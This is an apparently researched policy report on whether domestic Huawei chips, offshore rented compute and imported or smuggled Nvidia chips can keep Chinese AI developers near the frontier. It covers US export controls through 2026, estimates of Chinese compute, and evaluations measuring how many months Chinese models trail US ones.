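# Can domestic chips, offshore computing and selective chip imports sustain frontier AI in China?

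## Where Chinese AI developers get their computing power

Chinese AI companies get their computing power from three sources: chips made in China by Chinese manufacturers, foreign chips in data centres abroad that they rent and use remotely, and foreign chips inside China. The foreign chips inside China were imported under licence, imported before a ban took effect, or smuggled in. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to keep Chinese developers from training frontier models, which are models with general capability at or near the highest in the world at the time. Chinese models have still stayed fairly close to that level. How long they can do so depends on how much computing power the three sources provide together and how easily any one of them can be cut off.

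### Training, inference and the appetite for chips

Training builds a model by running it on vast numbers of examples, measuring the error each time and slightly adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. A large training run needs many thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. It splits more easily across separate groups of chips, but the need for it is continuous and grows with every new customer. Developers also use computing power, or compute, for research, including the trial runs they use to design the large one. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts all three uses and separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns. That distinction matters a lot for China because a firm that rents abroad may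 use far more than it owns.

Frontier developers need more compute each year because larger training runs have tended to produce better models and because their rivals keep enlarging theirs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells) and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer that added no capacity for two years would see its share of the total fall to roughly a tenth of what it had been, so a one-time stockpile of chips, however large, can only delay falling behind.

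### What an AI chip consists of

What people call an AI chip is really an assembly of parts, and different factories make them.

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. How many circuits for this fit on a die depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The most advanced nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which Chinese chipmakers cannot buy. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reached 7 nm in 2022 with older machines. According to CSIS, it did so by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposing them one over another.

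High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die in stacks and feeds it data. Without fast memory the arithmetic units wait. Nvidia's H200, for instance, carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4.8 terabytes a second from it, according to the data-centre contractor Introl in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026). It can therefore read its whole memory about 34 times a second. If a model filled that memory and needed every parameter for each word it produced, one user would get at most 34 words a second, no matter how quick the logic die was. (Real systems get round this in part by serving many users with each pass.)

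Packaging is a separate manufacturing step that joins the logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base, with very fine wiring between them. A shortage of packaging capacity or HBM can delay finished chips even when there are plenty of logic dies.

Computing power also depends on the links between chips. During training, the chips in a cluster constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave them idle. Fast links can also help compensate for weak chips. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, has built its Atlas 950 SuperPoD to join up to 8,192 of them into one logical computer. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field reports from Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) judge this an expensive but workable way to increase training throughput. They think it helps much less with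 the cost of inference.

### Two units of measurement

Chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to be useful, so most estimates convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. (Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Some forecasts instead use Nvidia's newer B300 as the unit (B300e). One B300e equals several H100e, and the exact ratio depends on the number format.

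These figures come from specification sheets and do not account for memory, links between chips or software. A Chinese chip may be worse in these areas than an Nvidia chip with the same rated speed, so an H100e total probably overstates domestic supply.

American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Under the October 2023 U.S. rule, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

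### The developers and their three sources

Six developers matter most to this question. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent are internet giants with large data centres and many other uses for chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are younger companies that focus on AI models and have much less money.

The main domestic chips are Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei designs them and SMIC makes their logic dies. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory, is the main hope for Chinese HBM. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference repeatedly told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the international leaders, and one called them "less than H100". Buyers therefore use more electricity and spend engineering time adapting models to unfamiliar hardware. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,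 reports that the government offers energy subsidies of up to 50% to firms that buy domestic chips.

Offshore compute comes from foreign chips in data centres outside China, often in Southeast Asia. In an AFP report that The Straits Times carried in November 2026, the investor Stephen Wu described Nvidia chips standing in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Chinese developers can thus use chips that no Chinese factory can match and that Washington does not let Nvidia ship to China, particularly its Blackwell generation. Graylin and colleagues found in July that frontier training in China still relied largely on offshore compute. Their evidence comes from conversations with insiders, not an audit, but those insiders had little to gain from admitting such a dependence.

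China imports foreign chips both legally and through smuggling. Nvidia sold Chinese customers several reduced models designed to fall just under successive American limits, and CSIS put sales of the first two, the A800 and H800, at 790,000. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of smuggled chips, which others had taken apart abroad and carried into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". Imported chips have an advantage over rented ones because the buyer keeps them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that earlier generations remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so imported chips can remain useful long after their sale becomes illegal.

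### US controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It has changed them often, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. The limit combines processing performance with the speed of chip-to-chip links, and Nvidia responds with chips that have slower links.
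- October 2023: BIS drops the test of link speed, adds one for performance per unit of chip area and extends the chip controls to 43 more countries. It also requires a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Renting remains open, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out at the time: Chinese firms could still use controlled chips through American and other foreign cloud companies.
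- December 2024: BIS brings HBM itself under control.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
- April 2025: The administration blocks the reduced chips that Nvidia and AMD make for China. In August it allows them again, in return for 15% of the revenue.
- January 2026: BIS begins to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. President Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025, with a 25% fee for the government, according to the legal-news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the ceiling at a TPP of 21,000, together with a limit on memory bandwidth.
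- November 2026: BIS restricts offshore rental, with a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), dates the rule's effect to 19 November.

For more than four years, Chinese companies could not freely buy the best Nvidia chips but could often rent them. That gap in the rules caused much of the growth in offshore computing.

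### Is it one strategy?

Beijing's published policy provides much stronger evidence of a plan to build chips at home for later than of a plan to rent computing power offshore and import chips in the meantime.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), covers 2026 to 2030. It includes a part on faster self-reliance in science and technology and a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*. But *Weekly China Insight* (2026), by the consultancy Kreab, notes that the plan refers to AI far more often than to integrated circuits, and infers that Beijing now measures success less by self-sufficiency in chips and more by how widely the economy uses AI. If so, planners would have some reason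 to tolerate foreign chips for a while.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang bluntly called for AI self-reliance at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou on 29 April 2026. His position matters because, according to CSIS, he heads both the Communist Party's commission on science and technology and the group that directs research money to semiconductor bottlenecks. *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, translates his demand as "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies", which covers everything from chipmaking to models. But the official English account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), reports that he also asked for deeper international collaboration on computing power. This more likely refers to diplomacy than to approval of renting servers in Malaysia, because it came alongside a call to implement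 China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

The most concrete measure is an order from late 2025. Reuters reported that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), the Reuters report as published by Free Malaysia Today, relies on two unnamed sources. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the order as in force, but the entry dates from the day of the report, so it does not show how strictly officials have applied the order since. As reported, the order applies only to data centres with state funding, so it does not cover a private company's lease on servers abroad.

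Harithas at CSIS makes the fullest case for a deliberate strategy, reasoning as a Chinese planner would. He argues that China needs to concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, not match the total American stock, and that in the near term it can assemble them from smuggled GPUs, downgraded Nvidia chips and domestic production. He points to the National Unified Computing Power Network of 2022, which is meant to pool computing power across the country much as a grid pools electricity. The argument is a good account of what a planner might do but weaker evidence of what Beijing has decided. It also explicitly excludes access to foreign clouds, the source that frontier training has relied on most.

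Harithas sees the three sources as coordinated, but Trivium's analysts see a conflict of interests. They argue that Beijing's reluctance to admit H200 chips in spring 2026, when Tencent had signalled that it would buy them, protected domestic chipmakers and directly harmed AI developers. Those developers earned roughly a hundredth of their American rivals' revenue and had been warning for months that they lacked the chips to serve their customers. A government running all three sources as one plan would probably not have held back a chip that its best laboratories wanted.

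Beijing most likely has a strategy for domestic chips and treats offshore computing and chip imports as stopgaps, which it tolerates or restrains as its chipmakers' interests require. It may instead have meant to keep the home market for Huawei and let developers train abroad. That would fit the order on state-funded data centres, the coolness towards the H200 and the heavy use of offshore Blackwell chips, but there is no sign that Beijing told developers to train abroad. The official measures push companies towards domestic chips, while the renting looks like what a company does when it is short of compute and can legally rent more. Graylin and colleagues likewise describe laboratories that restructured themselves around scarcity.

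Government control over each source affects how far it can replace the others. Beijing can invest heavily in Huawei and SMIC, but it cannot order a data centre in Johor to keep serving Chinese customers once Washington requires a licence. Licensed chip imports require both governments to consent at the same time.

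## What would count as success, and how far behind Chinese models are now

Whether the three sources supply enough compute depends on what Chinese developers need to do with it. People who argue about this use at least four tests, often without saying which, and China does well on some and badly on others.

### Four tests

The hardest test is whether the best Chinese model matches the best American one. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applied it in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. He wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Chinese state media use a version of the same test, and China Daily's *China narrowing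 AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%.

Others would count a roughly constant lag as success. Government evaluators and Epoch AI measure the lag in months, and *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates it at 3 to 12 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the lag in hacking ability as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best. Whether the lag stays steady is also the most useful test of compute supply, because a shortage that worsened every year should eventually make the lag grow.

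A third test is whether Chinese developers can carry out a training run as large as the largest anywhere. Harithas, at CSIS, imagines a planner with a similar aim, who wants enough chips in one place for one laboratory. China fails this test at home. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

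The last test is whether Chinese companies can serve good models cheaply to very many people. This fits Kreab's reading of the five-year plan, in which Beijing cares most about how widely the economy uses AI. That ability is also part of what worries CNAS, whose report describes low prices and free downloads spreading Chinese models abroad.

A country can pass one of these tests and fail another because they require different amounts of compute at different times. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch estimates that V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek reached a similar score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the training compute. A follower can do this because it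 sees which methods worked, and because those methods need less compute over time. So a country can stay a steady distance behind for some time without being able to do the largest training run.

Serving models is different again, because the need for chips grows with every customer. A laboratory could train an excellent model on one rented cluster and then have too few chips to serve its customers. Trivium reported that Chinese developers were complaining of roughly this problem in the spring. Conversely, plenty of mediocre chips would be enough to serve last year's models to everybody.

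### Calculating a lag

The capability lag is the time between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model matching it. Its length depends a lot on where one starts counting.

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single number, using a statistical model that estimates how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

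OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The first Chinese model to score 150 or more in Epoch AI's table was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, with 150.7, on 7 April 2026. The lag was 243 days, or eight months.

The lag can also be measured from the date when an American model first reached GLM-5.1's score of 150.7. GPT-5 had fallen just short, as had GPT-5 Pro in October, with 150.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 on 18 November 2025, 140 days before GLM-5.1, which makes the lag 4.6 months.

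Both calculations are correct. They differ because American scores hardly moved between August and November 2025 and then jumped by three points, and GLM-5.1 scored just above the flat stretch. Chinese models took eight months to match GPT-5, while American models had been clearly past GLM-5.1's level for 4.6 months when China reached it. Many disagreements about the lag probably come from choosing between these two measures, or from fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and measuring the distance between the lines.

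The estimated lag also depends on how uncertainty in the scores is treated. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 on 27 January 2026, which is within that range. Counting it as a match for GPT-5 gives a lag of under six months.

A percentage gap like China Daily's is harder to interpret than any of these. It is meaningless on an index with an arbitrary zero. Subtracting 100 from every Epoch score would leave the ranking and the distances between scores unchanged, but a 5% gap between 161 and 153 would become a 13% gap between 61 and 53.

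### Results for the 2026 models

The most careful general evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then analyzed the results with item response theory, a method from exam research that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts every model on one scale, even if some models did not take every test.

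V4 Pro performed close to GPT-5, which implies a lag of about eight months. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, while V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, about six months earlier. In hacking it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, about four months earlier.

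CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and British evaluators have found lags of about the same size. Both facts ease the concern that CAISI may be biased because it belongs to the department that writes the export controls. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a set of longer simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on the long ones. V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the main long one, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

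Most claims that China has caught up rest on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. K3 entered third on the 0-to-100 index published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), with a score of 57, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the forecaster scaling01 (2026) estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from this index, because K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. The same forecaster used early results to estimate K3's score on Epoch's index at 155.5, which puts it between two OpenAI models from February and March and gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

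K3 was further behind the best models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also gave K3 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to see how far it could exploit them. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The evaluators called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

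METR, a research group that tests AI agents, has no current figure for China. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. In its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about level with the frontier of late 2024, which implies a lag of over half a year. METR (2026) has since enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, and the forum user louismegatron points out that the data for the new version include no Chinese model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives limited staff time as one reason for such gaps. The omission is unfortunate because the British results suggest that Chinese models are weakest on long autonomous tasks.

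| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Measure | Comparable US models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | CAISI, nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May | Epoch AI, capabilities index | between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0–7.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
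| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | UK AISI, short and long hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 4 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Artificial Analysis index, lag by scaling01 | between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Epoch index as estimated by scaling01 | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 | 4.4–5.3 |

### The same model on three benchmarks

The estimated lag varies even more between individual benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and CAISI tested it alongside V4 Pro. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.6 scored 92% and V4 Pro 97%, so a Chinese model had overtaken it within 2.6 months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.6 scored 91% and V4 Pro 90%. GLM-5.2 later matched Opus 4.6, which makes the lag on that benchmark 4.3 months.

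In PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, models rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Opus 4.6 scored 60%, V4 Pro 44% and GLM-5.2 42%. Neither Chinese model had matched Opus 4.6, so the lag was more than four months, but its final length was still unknown.

The mathematics and science results probably deserve the least weight, because by July 2026 most strong models scored above 90% on both tests, which leaves little room for a lag to show. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on both, although Opus 4.8 was clearly better on all of CAISI's hacking and software tests.

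### What distorts the figure

Developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark, either on purpose or by accident when its questions and answers leak into the training data. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's. GLM-5.2's results differed in a similar way within a single field. It came within four points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs, but fell 18 points short on PortBench. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI warns of some evidence that developers tune open-weight models to benchmarks more aggressively.

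A more innocent explanation, that Chinese models are worse at long stretches of work, may account for part of their gap on PortBench. It can't be the only explanation, because V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on a partly private set of short abstract puzzles.

The choice of benchmarks matters even when nobody trains for them. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and that none tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which helps explain why K3 looks so close there. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs itself, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the overall lag at four months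 or more, with six as the best guess. That seems about right, and these results don't appear to support the claim that K3 has caught up, except in coding.

American companies also hold some models back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 under a restricted security programme, but its staff had been using it since 24 February. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on Epoch's index. The first generally available model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. The time China takes to reach 161 will therefore be two months longer if it is counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos rather than from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag of a model like K3 is unaffected, because it scores well below 161 and has to be compared with older American models. Claims that a Chinese model has caught up today are less secure, because the best American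 model on sale may not be the best in existence. CAISI's results, however, slightly overstate the capability of the American models customers can buy, because its staff switched off some of the protective filters for testing.

Price comparisons can exaggerate how much cheaper Chinese models are for the same ability. The CNAS report cites Chinese models selling for up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. UK AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, but V4 Pro got less far, and Opus is a premium product. V4 Pro's price advantage was much smaller when CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

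louismegatron argues that cheapness can make up for weakness, because one can run a Chinese model twice and still pay less. If a model solves a task with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so two tries turn 50% into 75%. The argument works where attempts really are independent and the user can tell which one succeeded. It fails where the model lacks the ability altogether, as K3 seems to when it comes to running its own code through a browser flaw. No number of retries raises a probability of zero.

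### Has the lag grown or shrunk since early 2025?

It grew during 2025 and shrank in the first seven months of 2026.

In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. That put it between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from that December, whose scores appear in Epoch AI's study of the frontier's rate of progress, so the lag was somewhere between one month and four. By December 2025 it had become much longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.6, almost exactly level with two OpenAI models from the middle of April, seven and a half months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was six to seven months behind in May 2026 and K3 about five in July. (These are rough figures. Epoch revises old scores as it adds data, and in 2026 it also changed the statistical model, as Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes. The January 2025 comparison draws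 on two editions of the index.)

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The lag in hacking ability also appears to have narrowed recently. UK AISI measured it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in spring 2026.

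However, a five-month lag now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since late 2024, up from 6 a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering. When R1 came out, it was about three points below the best American model. K3 was nearly six points below, by scaling01's estimate. China's lag in months was roughly back to what it had been in early 2025, or slightly worse, but its lag in capability was larger.

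The evidence since July is limited. Alibaba says its Qwen3.8 Max is second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV, but that is a developer's claim about its own preview. *DAYJOB* is a set of tests of professional office work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. On one of these tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4% and Qwen3.8 Max 20.3%, close to the 22.0% scored by OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol, while K3 scored only 13.4%. This is a good sign for the newest Chinese models, but it is a single vendor's test, and all of these models fail most of its tasks.

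By contrast, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months, which would be well above K3's lag but within the range of the past three years. scaling01's trend lines from July projected that Chinese models would reach 161 in about March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. Even a Chinese model that reached 161 in the first week of December 2026 would be more than seven months behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

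## Counting the compute that Chinese developers can use

Published estimates of the American lead in compute range from about five to more than forty times China's total. Part of this spread comes from secrecy about chip smuggling and cloud customers. But much of it depends on whether the estimates count only chips in China or all chips that Chinese firms use, whether they count only chips the firms own or all those they have access to, whether they measure arithmetic or memory, and whether they cover the whole country or a single developer.

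A count published in December 2026 by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan, who research chips and export controls, shows how much these choices matter. They estimate that American data centres hold about 11 times as much compute as Chinese ones, but that American users have only 8.1 times as much as Chinese users. They also estimate that the average top-five American developer has 10 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart when measured by arithmetic performance, and 6.2 times as much when measured by memory bandwidth.

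### Adding up the chips

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2026, shows every step of its estimate. For each type of chip, Zakaria estimated how many had reached Chinese users and multiplied that number by the chip's value in H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for instance, counts as about 0.77 H100e, so 650,000 of them add 499,000 H100e.

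For legal imports and domestic chips, he could rely largely on company disclosures and Epoch AI's sales data. For smuggled and offshore chips, he needed a Monte Carlo simulation. This method draws a random value from the plausible range for each unknown quantity and repeats the process many thousands of times to show how much the resulting totals vary.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
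|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Offshore compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The range for the total matches the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends. The true total would lie at either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the total would more likely fall between about 2.2 and 4.0 million. But the estimates are sensitive to new evidence. Zakaria raised the median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of a single case, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

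Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need. He too arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared numbers only after they had finished. The match is weaker support than it sounds, because Corvino says his method involved more "vibes-based guessing" and admits that both counts could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of the 20 million it uses as the world total, so the two counts agree quite closely on compute inside the country. Adding offshore compute raises the share in ChinaTalk's count to 14%.

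They disagree mainly about smuggling. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, which it calls roughly a third of China's total, so the total must be near 2 million and everything else near 1.3 million. ChinaTalk's legal imports and domestic chips add up to nearly the same, 1.36 million. (That part of the agreement proves little, because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch.)

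*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) measures restricted chips by the electricity they draw and finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run around 1.1 million H100s. Blackwell chips do more work per watt, so 1.5 gigawatts of Blackwells alone would be equivalent to nearly 2 million H100e. Both figures are well above Epoch's median, but Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025, so smuggling during 2026 may explain some of the difference.

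China's government also publishes totals, but in exaflops (billion billion operations a second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 exaflops with 16-bit numbers, which is about 800,000 H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to an official speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. If that also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, not far below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in China. But the total would then have doubled in six months, whereas the market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025. The two official figures may well use different definitions.

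### By location or by user

Counting compute by user, including what Chinese developers rent abroad, is a better guide to the models they are releasing now than counting it by location. The count by location shows what China would keep if all foreign rental stopped tomorrow.

Pilz and Khan's two national ratios also imply how much of Chinese developers' compute is offshore. Call the compute inside China C, and let f be the fraction of all Chinese-used compute that sits abroad. Chinese users then have C / (1 − f). American data centres hold 11C. If American users have k times as much as American data centres hold, the ratio by user is

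11k(1 − f) = 8.1, so f = 1 − 0.74 / k.

With k at 1, the offshore share is 26%. American companies also use data centres in other countries, so k is probably a little higher, and at 1.1 the share rises to 33%. This fits well with an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the independent Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that she puts the share at roughly 30%. ChinaTalk's medians gave 36% early in the year.

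Pilz and Khan estimate offshore compute at 670,000 B300e. If that is 26% to 33% of all the compute Chinese users have, the total is 2.0 to 2.5 million B300e, of which 1.4 to 1.9 million is inside China.

### Owned or reachable

Chip ownership is easier to trace than chip use, but it can be very misleading about how much compute AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) reports that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. In the United States, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts the chips Chinese companies own but leaves out smuggled ones, which lowers its total for China further.

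Counting only what China owns makes the American lead look enormous. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of America's, a lead of more than 20 to 1. Rented compute narrows it, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows by how much. King could only bound the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. (The lower bound has the same digits as Pilz and Khan's offshore estimate, but theirs is in B300e and therefore more than twice as large.)

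ChinaTalk tried to narrow this down by listing known projects. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses and the American company Oracle runs, followed by Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements. He also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

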